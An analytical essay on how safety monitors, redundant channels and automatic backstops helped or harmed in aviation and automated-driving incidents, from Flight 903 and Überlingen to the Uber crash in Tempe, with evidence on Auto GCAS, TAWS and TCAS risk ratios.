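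On Flight 903, the displays went blank because a monitor reset a working data link that supplied them. The monitor was designed to detect faults in the link by checking whether the data were physically plausible. Its designers had decided that no airliner would roll faster than 40 degrees per second, so the monitor treated any higher figure as a fault. When the aircraft did roll faster than that, the monitor automatically reset the link.

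Littlewood and Rushby call the monitor's action "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect" because the program met its specification. More verification would therefore not have prevented the reset.

In normal flight, a fast roll reading is a good sign of a broken link. Airliners roll gently, so a monitor with this limit could run for years without a false alarm and have a very low false-alarm rate per flight hour. Its false alarms would occur almost entirely in violent upsets, when the pilots need their instruments most. Any estimate of the harm from a false intervention has to be based on those upsets, not on an average flight.

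Raising the limit to 80 degrees per second would have made such a reset less likely but would also have let more corrupted data through. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor for that system, and suggest that it should not have had this kind of monitor. Alternatives included a more fault-tolerant data link or a *checksum*, a number calculated from each message's contents and sent with it so that the receiver can tell whether the message changed in transit. A checksum tests the link directly, and the result does not depend on how fast the aircraft is rolling.

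FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB blamed the crew for letting the airspeed fall as they levelled off, using the automatic throttle improperly and recovering poorly from the stall. The monitor did not cause the upset. It is harder to say how much the blank displays contributed, since the pilots did recover.

### What voting can cure

All four cases ended in an unwanted intervention, but a vote among three sensors would have prevented only some of them.

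| Case | What was wrong | Would the middle of three readings have been right? |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | A filter let through spikes from one air data unit | Yes |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Two of three sensors froze at nearly the same angle | No |
| 737 MAX crashes | MCAS used a single sensor, and it was wrong | Yes, but the aircraft had only two |
| American 903 | The limit on plausible roll rates was too low | Yes, and the monitor would still have reset the link |

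Voting works when only one sensor fails. It would have been an easy fix for MCAS, and on Qantas 72, using the middle of the three readings would have worked better than Airbus's filter. Airbus's decision was still reasonable, because the 1991 test flight had shown that the two sensors on the right could be wrong together, and using the middle reading doesn't protect against that.

When most of the sensors fail in the same way, a vote can make matters worse by causing the computers to discard the one correct reading. A fourth vane of the same model would not have helped much on the Lufthansa flight if it had frozen too. A more useful check compares the vanes with an estimate that ice on a vane cannot affect, such as an angle of attack calculated from the aircraft's speed, weight and acceleration. EASA wanted something similar for the MAX. Such estimates are less precise than a working vane,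 so the check needs a wide tolerance. The Lufthansa readings were only 0.3 degrees above the limit when the protection acted, and the check might not have detected an error that small until it grew.

Two sensors are enough if the function can safely switch off. Comparing them doesn't show which reading is wrong, but the redesigned MCAS can shut down when they disagree, because the FAA found that the MAX could continue to fly and land safely without it. One bad sensor now disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. This is acceptable for a function that pilots rarely need, but it would be less acceptable for a backstop that has to catch frequent errors by a learned controller, because a single faulty sensor would then leave the vehicle unprotected.

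Adding sensors would not have prevented the monitor's error on Flight 903. Three perfect sensors would all have measured a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, and the monitor would have made the same error.

The consequences also depended on how much each function could do. On Qantas 72, the false command ended within seconds, and the captain then regained control. Close to the ground, the A330's computers waited two seconds before acting on a high angle of attack and rejected any air data unit that stayed wrong for one second, so the same spikes could not have pitched the aircraft down there. MCAS had no such limit and could activate repeatedly, with each activation adding to the one before unless the pilots reversed it.

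A designer who can't rule out wrong data can still limit the harm by restricting how far and how long the backstop may act, and by giving people a quick way to stop it. Those restrictions can also keep the backstop from intervening when it is needed. For example, a stall protection that shuts off after two seconds may do so during a real stall. An off switch is also of little use to a passenger asleep in a driverless car.

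### What investigations leave out

These investigations show that a backstop can injure or kill people on an aircraft that was flying normally, but not whether aircraft are safer without one, because investigators start from the flights that went wrong.

Flight 903 is an example of the kind of accident that is missing from the record when a backstop prevents it. It began with an accidental stall, and the A300 had conventional controls without the stall protection of later Airbus aircraft. On an A330, the computers would probably have lowered the nose in time, and few people would have heard of the flight.

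The ATSB put its case in proportion better than most investigators do, by stating the fleet's total flight hours. One false pitch-down in 28 million hours injured 119 people and killed nobody. If the protection prevented even one fatal stall in the same period, it saved lives on balance. That seems likely, but it can't be confirmed from the report on Flight 72, which doesn't count prevented stalls.

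Harmless faults are also easy to miss. The air data unit on Flight 72 had produced the same kind of spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006, and a unit on another Qantas A330 did so in December 2008. Neither episode caused a pitch-down. The fault therefore caused a dive in one of three known cases, but an engineer who knew only about the accident might conclude that it always does.

Airlines' routine flight recordings are a better source for such counts because they include uneventful flights. After the Lufthansa incident, the BFU collected several analyses of how often angle-of-attack sensors had stuck at a constant value. The analyses used different methods, some of which the investigators did not know. The BFU postponed estimating the probability of a similar incident until after its interim report.

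## Accidents in which redundant channels were mismanaged or in conflict

The way engineers combine redundant channels can cause an accident even when most of the parts work. The comparison logic may reject a working channel or restore a broken one, and two working controllers may give opposite instructions. Whether the second controller is to blame depends on what would have happened without it. For example, if a vehicle crashed because somebody had switched off its backup safety system, the crash is evidence in favor of having one.

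### Three computers that rejected one another

The AFTI/F-16 was an experimental American fighter that flew in the early 1980s with three digital flight control computers and a simple analogue backup. Earlier designs needed four channels to keep working fully after two failures, so doing the same with three would save money. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988), a NASA report on the flight tests, found that design oversights caused more trouble than hardware failures.

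The three computers ran on separate clocks, so they read the sensors at slightly different moments and could get slightly different values. On flight 44, the pilot was holding full rudder pedal at 170 knots, the speed below which the software reduced the effect of the pedals. The computers' speed readings differed by about 3 knots, so each computer applied a different amount of the pedal command. Each then used its own amount as the starting value for an integrator, a calculation that keeps a running total. The computers' commands to the canards (small control surfaces near the nose) drifted apart, and each computer marked the other two as failed.

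The analogue backup should then have taken over, but another mistake in the redundancy management software prevented it. The designers had assumed that two computers could not fail at the same time and had made no provision for it. The pilot could not reset the system and landed safely on one computer. No hardware had failed. On two earlier flights the system had reported a single channel as failed, and the programme had accepted the risk that the clocks might cause several such reports at once.

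The disagreement on flight 44 could not have occurred with a single computer, and one computer was enough to fly the aircraft home. Redundancy caused the loss of two working channels on that flight and provided no benefit.

Correcting such mismatches was also error-prone. After a similar false alarm, engineers changed the software to make the three computers vote on the position of a switch in the roll control. The new software passed its simulation tests, but the alarm came back in flight because each computer, after voting correctly, still used its own value instead of the result of the vote.

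A protective device caused another false intervention. Relays disconnected the flight control system from its main electrical supply if the voltage rose above 35 volts. While practising for an engine failure, the pilot started the emergency power unit at high engine speed, and the voltage peaked at 36 volts, opening the relays. With nothing drawing current, the voltage rose to 40 volts and kept them open, which left the flight controls on battery power. Every component was working within its specification, but the engineers had ground-tested the combination only at lower engine speeds.

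Mackall reported that the hardware was much more reliable than expected. In 175 hours of flight, the only hardware failure was an electrical connector. The computers averaged 6,200 hours between failures, compared with a predicted 1,200, so a single computer would have had about a 3 per cent chance of failing during the flight tests. The redundancy caused several problems while protecting against a failure that probably would not have occurred during the tests. It was not worth those problems for one year of testing, but it could be over the life of a fleet, once engineers have removed the design mistakes. The F-16 also depends on its flight control system for stability, so if it had only one computer, a computer failure could cause the loss of the aircraft.

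Mackall recommended giving every channel the same sensor values and avoiding separate clocks, because nobody could test every timing difference that separate clocks allowed between the computers. The specification also set limits for component failures but none for wrongly declaring a component failed, so the designers had no target for the kind of fault that occurred on flight 44.

The tests also showed a problem with simple backups. The digital primary controller could take the aircraft outside the analogue backup's safe set, to extremes of speed and angle at which the backup could not protect it. Mackall thought the aircraft needed a more capable backup, which would also have been more complicated.

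### A broken sensor back in use

Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing out of Perth on 1 August 2005 when its displays indicated that it was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The aircraft pitched up and climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

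The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) attributes the upset to an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The unit that measured the aircraft's motion had six accelerometers, so it could keep working if some of them failed. When number 5 failed in June 2001, the software stopped using it. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one gave high readings.

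The aircraft's maintenance computer stored a record of accelerometer number 5's failure, but the unit's software did not check that record when it restarted, which happened whenever the aircraft's power was switched off and on. When accelerometer number 6 failed in August 2005, the software correctly excluded it but also resumed using the faulty number 5 in the flight control calculations. The crew noticed the upset about a second later.

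This error had been in the software since its original certification. Other functions masked it in one version, but a 1998 revision exposed it again. No test had included the whole sequence of a high reading, a restart and a second failure. The manufacturer knew of four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, but none had produced wrong output, because their sensors had not failed in this way.

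Boeing also treated the spare sensors as a way to postpone repairs, and told the ATSB that replacing a unit after a first internal failure was an economic decision, not a safety one. By the day of the flight, a processor and a gyroscope in the same unit had failed as well. Postponing the repairs was within the rules. This resembles Sagan's overcompensation, except that the manufacturer had planned for it, and it would have been safe if the software had kept track of the failed parts.

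But another redundant check made the upset less severe by limiting the effect of the wrong values. The 777's main flight computers compared the unit's accelerations with those from a separate secondary unit. During development, Boeing's analysis had concluded that this check was unnecessary because the errors it guarded against could not occur, but Boeing kept it.

The crew had no checklist for unreliable airspeed because the designers expected the redundancy to prevent the problem. Boeing added one in 2006. Within a month of the flight, the FAA ordered airlines to reinstall the older software that masked the error, and the manufacturer then wrote a corrected version. Boeing also advised airlines not to fly with the secondary unit out of service, which it had previously allowed.

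### The fuel computer that kept control

On the A340, the fault was in choosing which of two computers should be in charge. On 8 February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic A340-600 with 311 people on board was flying from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power over the Netherlands. A few minutes later a second engine began to fail. The pilots opened valves that let the engines share fuel, the second engine recovered, and the aircraft landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

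Fuel remained on board, but it had stopped moving from the centre, tail and outer wing tanks to the inner tanks that fed the engines. Two computers controlled these transfers, one as master and the other as standby. FlightGlobal reported that the healthier computer acted as master. The crew had reset both before departure, and one had indicated another fault soon after take-off.

The master then lost the outputs it used to command the fuel transfers. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) concluded that the master did not hand over control, possibly because the standby computer had a lower health status. The selection logic compared the health of the two computers, which is a poor guide to whether fuel is reaching the engines.

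The master had also lost the data link used to warn the crew. A separate device could have triggered a low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored its data whenever it detected at least one working fuel computer. The device could therefore provide a warning if both fuel computers failed completely, but not if one kept running without functioning properly. FlightGlobal reported that automatic transfer from the centre tank stopped three hours into the flight, about eight hours before the first engine lost power.

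A single fuel computer with the same fault would also have stopped transferring fuel, so having two did not cause this emergency. The second computer failed to help, and the design suppressed the backup warning that could have. The designers presumably did this because two fuel warnings based on different measurements could contradict each other.

The British CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* records that the investigators wanted regulators to require a low-fuel warning independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2006-0287* (2006) covered modifications to Airbus's fuel and warning computers. Littlewood and Rushby's proposed check on how the fuel is distributed among the tanks would have had hours to raise the alarm.

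### A pitch-down during a computer switchover

It is less clear whether redundancy helped or harmed the JetBlue A320 that pitched down on 30 October 2025. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries. These figures come from *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), a copy of the NTSB's factual account on the independent site NTSB Reports.

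JetBlue identified the elevator computer ELAC 2 as the source of the uncommanded movement and replaced the computer. The airline's service report, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, also records a pitch fault in ELAC 2. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened as control passed from one ELAC to the other.

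The fault message and the switchover suggest that ELAC 2's monitoring channel detected a disagreement and disconnected the computer. If corrupted data in ELAC 2 had already moved the elevators, the monitor acted too late to prevent the injuries, but the change of computer helped to end the pitch-down. If the handover itself moved the elevators, the monitor worked and the redundancy management caused the injuries. The published findings do not establish the order of events. The NTSB mentions only a concern about the ELAC software's design as a possible contributing factor, and describes the investigation as still open.

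Passengers who sued JetBlue and Airbus favour the second explanation. Their complaint alleges that JetBlue knew of a fleet-wide autopilot problem during ELAC switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but it is consistent with the BEA's description. So is Airbus's explanation that solar radiation corrupted the data, because the corruption could have triggered the switchover.

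EASA and the FAA did not wait for an answer and made Airbus's corrective action mandatory on 28 November 2025. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that the order covered the A319, A320 and A321. Most of the aircraft needed only a return to an earlier version of the ELAC software, a quick remedy like the one the FAA had chosen for the 777. Having two ELACs protects an aircraft well against the failure of one computer, but both run the same software, so a design weakness affects both of them and thousands of other aircraft.

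### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after two working safeguards gave opposite instructions. All 71 people on board died. The aircraft had been flying on crossing courses at 36,000 feet, and an air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both.

Both aircraft had a *traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate so that if one advises a climb, the other advises a descent, and in this case they did so correctly. Germany's BFU reconstructed the sequence of events in its final report of May 2004.

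| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
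| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS issued an instruction to climb. The co-pilot pointed out the instruction, but a colleague answered that the controller was sending them down, and they continued. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft were now descending towards the same point.

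Either TCAS or air traffic control alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew obeyed the air traffic controller and the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS. This is the clearest case here in which the presence of a second controller contributed to deaths.

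The rules did not make clear whether crews should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had already narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

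The controller had also lost some of his own safeguards. Maintenance had disabled the visual warning of conflicts on his radar display, and he was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. German controllers in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning and tried to telephone Zurich, but the main lines were out of service for maintenance and the backup line was faulty. If these safeguards had been working, he would probably have separated the aircraft early enough that TCAS would not have issued an instruction. The accident therefore depended on both a conflict between two active safeguards and the absence of several others.

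In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if an air traffic controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre against the instruction. Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it updates about every second and coordinates both aircraft, while a controller may not know what it has advised. A later version, TCAS 7.1, improved the logic for reversing its advice when one aircraft is not following it. Europe required that version on existing airliners from December 2015.

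The new rule works only if pilots obey it within seconds. It also prevents the controller from correcting a mistaken TCAS instruction, which is acceptable only if such mistakes are much rarer than the conflicts the rule prevents.

### Braking that Uber had switched off

On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's computer was driving, to avoid a conflict between the two controllers.

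According to the NTSB's investigation, Uber was concerned that its radar and Volvo's would interfere with each other. The Volvo's brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake. Therefore, when the car was under computer control, only Uber's software could brake automatically, and a human operator could overrule it.

The NTSB reconstructed what Uber's system did.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
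|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software finds that steering will not avoid her, and a one-second delay begins |
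| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore failed to recognise that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road, although the sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. Uber also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

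Uber had added the one-second delay because its software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for each of them would have been dangerous. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over. But the alarm sounded only when the delay had ended, so the operator had no warning during the second in which Uber was relying on her.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alarm and slowed the car gently. Not braking hard when a collision was unavoidable was a mistake whatever the false-alarm rate, because a slower impact is much less likely to kill a pedestrian. The car was doing about 43 mph when the delay began. If it had started braking then at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph if the brakes responded instantly, or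 27 mph if they took 0.3 seconds to act.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and a simulation is weaker evidence than a road test, but the margin is large. The main reason is that Volvo's system would have started braking earlier, without waiting for confirmation.

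The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked at the road only about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the drive as the probable cause and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent operators from becoming complacent. Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one a few months earlier, so she was the only human check on the driving when the other checks were weak or switched off.

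The harm in Tempe came from the lack of a second controller, but the crash also shows why companies switch such controllers off. An extra braking system needs compatible sensors and a rule for who controls the brakes, and both take work. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the system brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent, and went back to two operators. It also changed the radar arrangement so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on while the computer was driving.

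### One remote team for a whole fleet

Waymo's cars have no operator on board, but they can send requests for help to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained the stoppages in a blog post three days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Requests for confirmation spiked, and the resulting backlog delayed some of the answers. Waymo did not say how many cars were waiting at once or how long they waited.

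An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. Staffing based on an ordinary day assumes that cars need help at different times, just as multiplying failure probabilities assumes that channels fail independently. The staffing assumption fails in a power cut because hundreds of cars need help at the same time for the same reason.

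A single car waiting at a junction for a minute does little harm, but a fleet of stopped cars can block each other, other drivers and emergency vehicles. Testing one car or a small fleet would not have revealed this problem, and Waymo said the procedure had worked during smaller outages.

The second controller caused much of this delay. If the cars had not asked for confirmation, they would have treated the dark lights as four-way stops and driven on, as Waymo had designed them to do. Some might also have made a dangerous mistake that a person would have caught. Waymo has not published how often its staff reject such requests, which would show how useful the confirmations were.

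Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It planned to send its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue but will give remote staff fewer chances to stop a car that has misjudged a junction.

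## Aviation accident statistics before and after backstops

Three aviation systems have been in service long enough for people to try to count the crashes they prevented, which don't appear in accident investigations. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16, takes control from the pilot. Ground-proximity warning systems and airborne collision avoidance systems mostly give the pilot instructions.

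### An unconscious pilot over Arizona

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for him to recover, and a recorded cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", but he was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the rate it had been falling. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself.

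The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored terrain map and intervenes when the path meets the terrain or the safety buffer added to it. The test is the same as for the car approaching the wall, except that the maneuver is a pull-up instead of braking.

The designers also needed to know how long the system should wait before taking over. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from various angles and speeds and started a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From these flights, the designers concluded that an alert pilot would already have pulled up by 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. An automatic recovery that began later than that would not annoy an alert pilot.

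The requirements for Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system therefore does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or if the aircraft is too slow, its angle of attack is too high, or a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or switch the system off.

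Each of these exceptions leaves some crashes the system can't prevent. But Hobbs and colleagues report that the order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. Littlewood and Rushby's formula leaves out the harm from losing the system's protection in this way, unless someone adds it to c2.

### What the count of saved pilots shows

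Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, which may be an earlier count.

These cases are unusually good evidence that the system prevented crashes, because it acts so late that a pilot who has not yet responded has almost no time left, and the aircraft records each activation. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one of the first saves, in which a pilot was diving steeply to fire at a ground target and the system pulled him out a split second before impact. Some of the pilots might have recovered just in time without the system, but probably not many.

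Earlier losses also make the total plausible. The US Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). At that rate of about 2.6 crashes a year, the fleet would have had 12 crashes in about four and a half years.

The system's success rate is harder to work out. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes into terrain, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the same figure as the Air Force's hope before the system entered service, so it is a forecast. Twelve saves are too few to confirm it. Even if no equipped F-16 had ever hit the ground, a system that worked only 78 per cent of the time would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

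A count of saves also omits any crashes the system caused and any increase in risk-taking. If pilots fly lower because they trust Auto GCAS, they will need rescuing more often, and each rescue adds to the count even though they might not have got into trouble without the system. Comparing terrain crashes per flight hour in equipped and unequipped F-16s would avoid this problem, but neither count of saves comes with flight hours. A drop in crashes per year would not be enough to show an improvement either, because the Air Force has fewer F-16s than in the 1990s.

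F-16s crash into terrain often enough for a before-and-after comparison to work. If the rate stayed at 2.6 crashes a year, the fleet would have about a 7 per cent chance of a year without one and about a 0.5 per cent chance of two consecutive years without one.

Some F-16s that crashed did not have the system. Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, died on 4 April 2018 while practising an aerobatic manoeuvre in Nevada, according to Air Combat Command's *F-16CM Thunderbird Accident Investigation Released*. Investigators concluded that he had lost consciousness under high g-forces, like the student in 2016. An Air Force statement quoted in a pilots' forum thread, *Nellis F-16 Thunderbird Crash* (2018), said that the team's jets did not yet have Auto GCAS and would get it that November. The system might not have saved him, because display pilots fly so close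 to the ground that they need very small buffers or none.

An earlier crash more directly supports using a system that takes control instead of giving a warning. In April 2013, an F-16 pilot preparing to land at Bagram in Afghanistan descended into mountains hidden by cloud. The aircraft gave low-altitude warnings, but the pilot did not act in time, according to the Accident Investigation Board's *Summary of Facts and Statement of Opinion*.

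### Ground-proximity warnings

The first generation of the *ground-proximity warning system* (GPWS), which American airlines have had to carry since the mid-1970s, used a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground directly below. If that height was shrinking too fast, a voice told the pilots to pull up. The system could not detect terrain ahead, so a warning about a cliff or steep slope might come only seconds before impact. It also gave false warnings when rising ground made the height shrink quickly on a safe approach.

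The second generation, the *terrain awareness and warning system* (TAWS), compares the aircraft's position and direction with a terrain map. It can warn of a mountain ahead much earlier than the first generation could, and it is less likely to sound during a normal approach to a runway on the map.

Accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, known as *controlled flight into terrain*, became much rarer between the 1960s and the early 2000s. The American pilots' association AOPA reports that large western-built jets in North America and western Europe had one such accident per 830,000 flights from 1965 to 1974 and one per 91 million from 1995 to 2002, a rate about 110 times lower.

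The later rate must be based on very few accidents. If these regions had roughly 11 million such flights a year, one accident per 91 million flights means about one accident in the eight years. A fleet expected to have five or six accidents could occasionally have only one by chance. But even if the expected number was five or six, the risk fell about twentyfold, so chance does not explain the improvement.

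It is less clear how much each generation contributed to the improvement, because the comparison skips the two decades in which airlines used the first, GPWS. Flightradar24's *What is EGPWS* gives a hint of GPWS's effect. The world lost an average of 3.5 commercial aircraft a year to these accidents before the 1970s and 2 a year during that decade. Traffic was growing, so the risk per flight fell by more than these counts suggest. But Britain's CAA still listed these accidents as the largest single cause, with more than 2,000 deaths, and wrote that "it had been hoped" GPWS would reduce them.

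The second generation can't fully explain the 1995–2002 figure either, because airlines were only beginning to install it. American airlines had until March 2005 to fit it to their existing aircraft. Comparing aircraft with and without it gives better evidence. Potter (2006), *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, a report to an American aviation safety group, found that no US-registered aircraft with TAWS had ever had such an accident. Don Bateman, chief engineer at its manufacturer Honeywell, knew of more than 30 incidents in which TAWS had given crews a timely warning, according to FlightGlobal. Bateman had a commercial interest, and some of those crews might have noticed the terrain anyway, but the incidents are still some evidence that TAWS helped.

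### What else changed

Most other safeguards against flying into terrain were also changing during this period. Satellite navigation and electronic map displays made it easier for pilots to know where they were. In the 1970s, American controllers' radar gained an automatic alarm for aircraft flying too low. Airlines trained crews specifically to avoid flying into terrain and to respond at once to a warning.

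Flight Safety Foundation reports an Airbus analysis in which the rate of these accidents fell sevenfold between 1997 and 2017. It attributes the drop largely to modern cockpit displays and the better navigation they allowed, along with advances such as ground-proximity warnings. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* also credits the combination of displays, navigation and warnings on the airliners introduced from the 1980s. Because these technologies arrived together on the same new aircraft, the accident rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

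Comparing regions does not isolate the effect of TAWS either, because regions where airlines were slower to retrofit it also tended to have older aircraft and fewer navigation aids on the ground. In FlightGlobal's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall*, Bateman put the risk in those two regions at one accident in 93 million flights, and at a "stagnant" one in 16 million elsewhere. He attributed only part of the improvement to the warning systems. The figure of one in 16 million is also doubtful. If it had held since 1975, airlines elsewhere would have started out about twenty times safer than North American and western European airlines had been in the preceding decade.

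The remaining accidents show why a warning gives less protection than a backstop that can control the aircraft. On 27 November 1983, the captain of an Avianca Boeing 747 approaching Madrid answered the first-generation alarm with "bueno, bueno" ("all right, all right") and did not climb. The aircraft hit a hill, killing 181 people. As American Airlines Flight 965 descended towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, the crew responded to the alarm at once. But they had only about 12 seconds and left the speed brakes extended, which reduced the climb, and 159 people died.

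The terrain map made the alarm sound earlier, but it did not stop pilots from distrusting it. During a demonstration flight in Indonesia on 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet flew into Mount Salak with 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the terrain warning system (TAWS) had sounded 38 seconds before impact. The captain switched it off because he thought the terrain map was wrong. The investigators' simulations showed that the crew could have avoided the mountain by turning away within 24 seconds of the first warning.

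An automatic pull-up would probably have prevented the crash in Indonesia. However, it would also have acted on every false alarm that pilots rightly ignored. Because a large airliner can't pull up as hard as an F-16, the system would have to act much earlier, and so would intervene unnecessarily more often.

### The risk ratio for collision avoidance

TCAS, the collision avoidance system involved in the Überlingen accident, estimates the time until another aircraft is closest by dividing the distance between the two aircraft by their closing speed. For two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots, this time is 30 seconds. TCAS announces the traffic first and gives an instruction only if the time gets too short. The instruction may be to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but never to turn.

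Mid-air collisions between airliners are so rare that accident counts say little about how well TCAS works. Researchers instead simulate many encounters based on radar recordings, with and without TCAS, and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result is the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

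Near collisions that occur with TCAS in use are either *unresolved* or *induced*. An unresolved near collision would have happened anyway, and TCAS failed to prevent it. An induced one happens because TCAS issued an instruction to manoeuvre when the aircraft would otherwise have passed safely. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without TCAS. With TCAS, 100 of those still do, and so do 20 encounters that had ended safely without it. The risk ratio is (100 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.12, of which 0.02 is induced.

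Because the ratio includes the harm that the system causes, it is a more direct measure of whether the second controller improves safety than a count of saves. A ratio above 1 would mean that aircraft were safer without the system. A designer can lower the ratio while increasing the harm the system causes, and passengers on aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely might reasonably object.

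The International Civil Aviation Organization's technical standards set limits on the ratio, assuming that the crew of one's own aircraft follows the instructions.

| The other aircraft | Highest permitted risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Has no collision avoidance system | 0.18 |
| Has one, but its crew does not respond | 0.32 |
| Has one, and its crew responds | 0.04 |

The limit on collision risk is higher when the other crew ignores its TCAS than when the other aircraft has none. Two TCAS units coordinate their instructions, so if one crew doesn't follow its instruction, the other aircraft may already be climbing or descending the wrong way, as happened at Überlingen.

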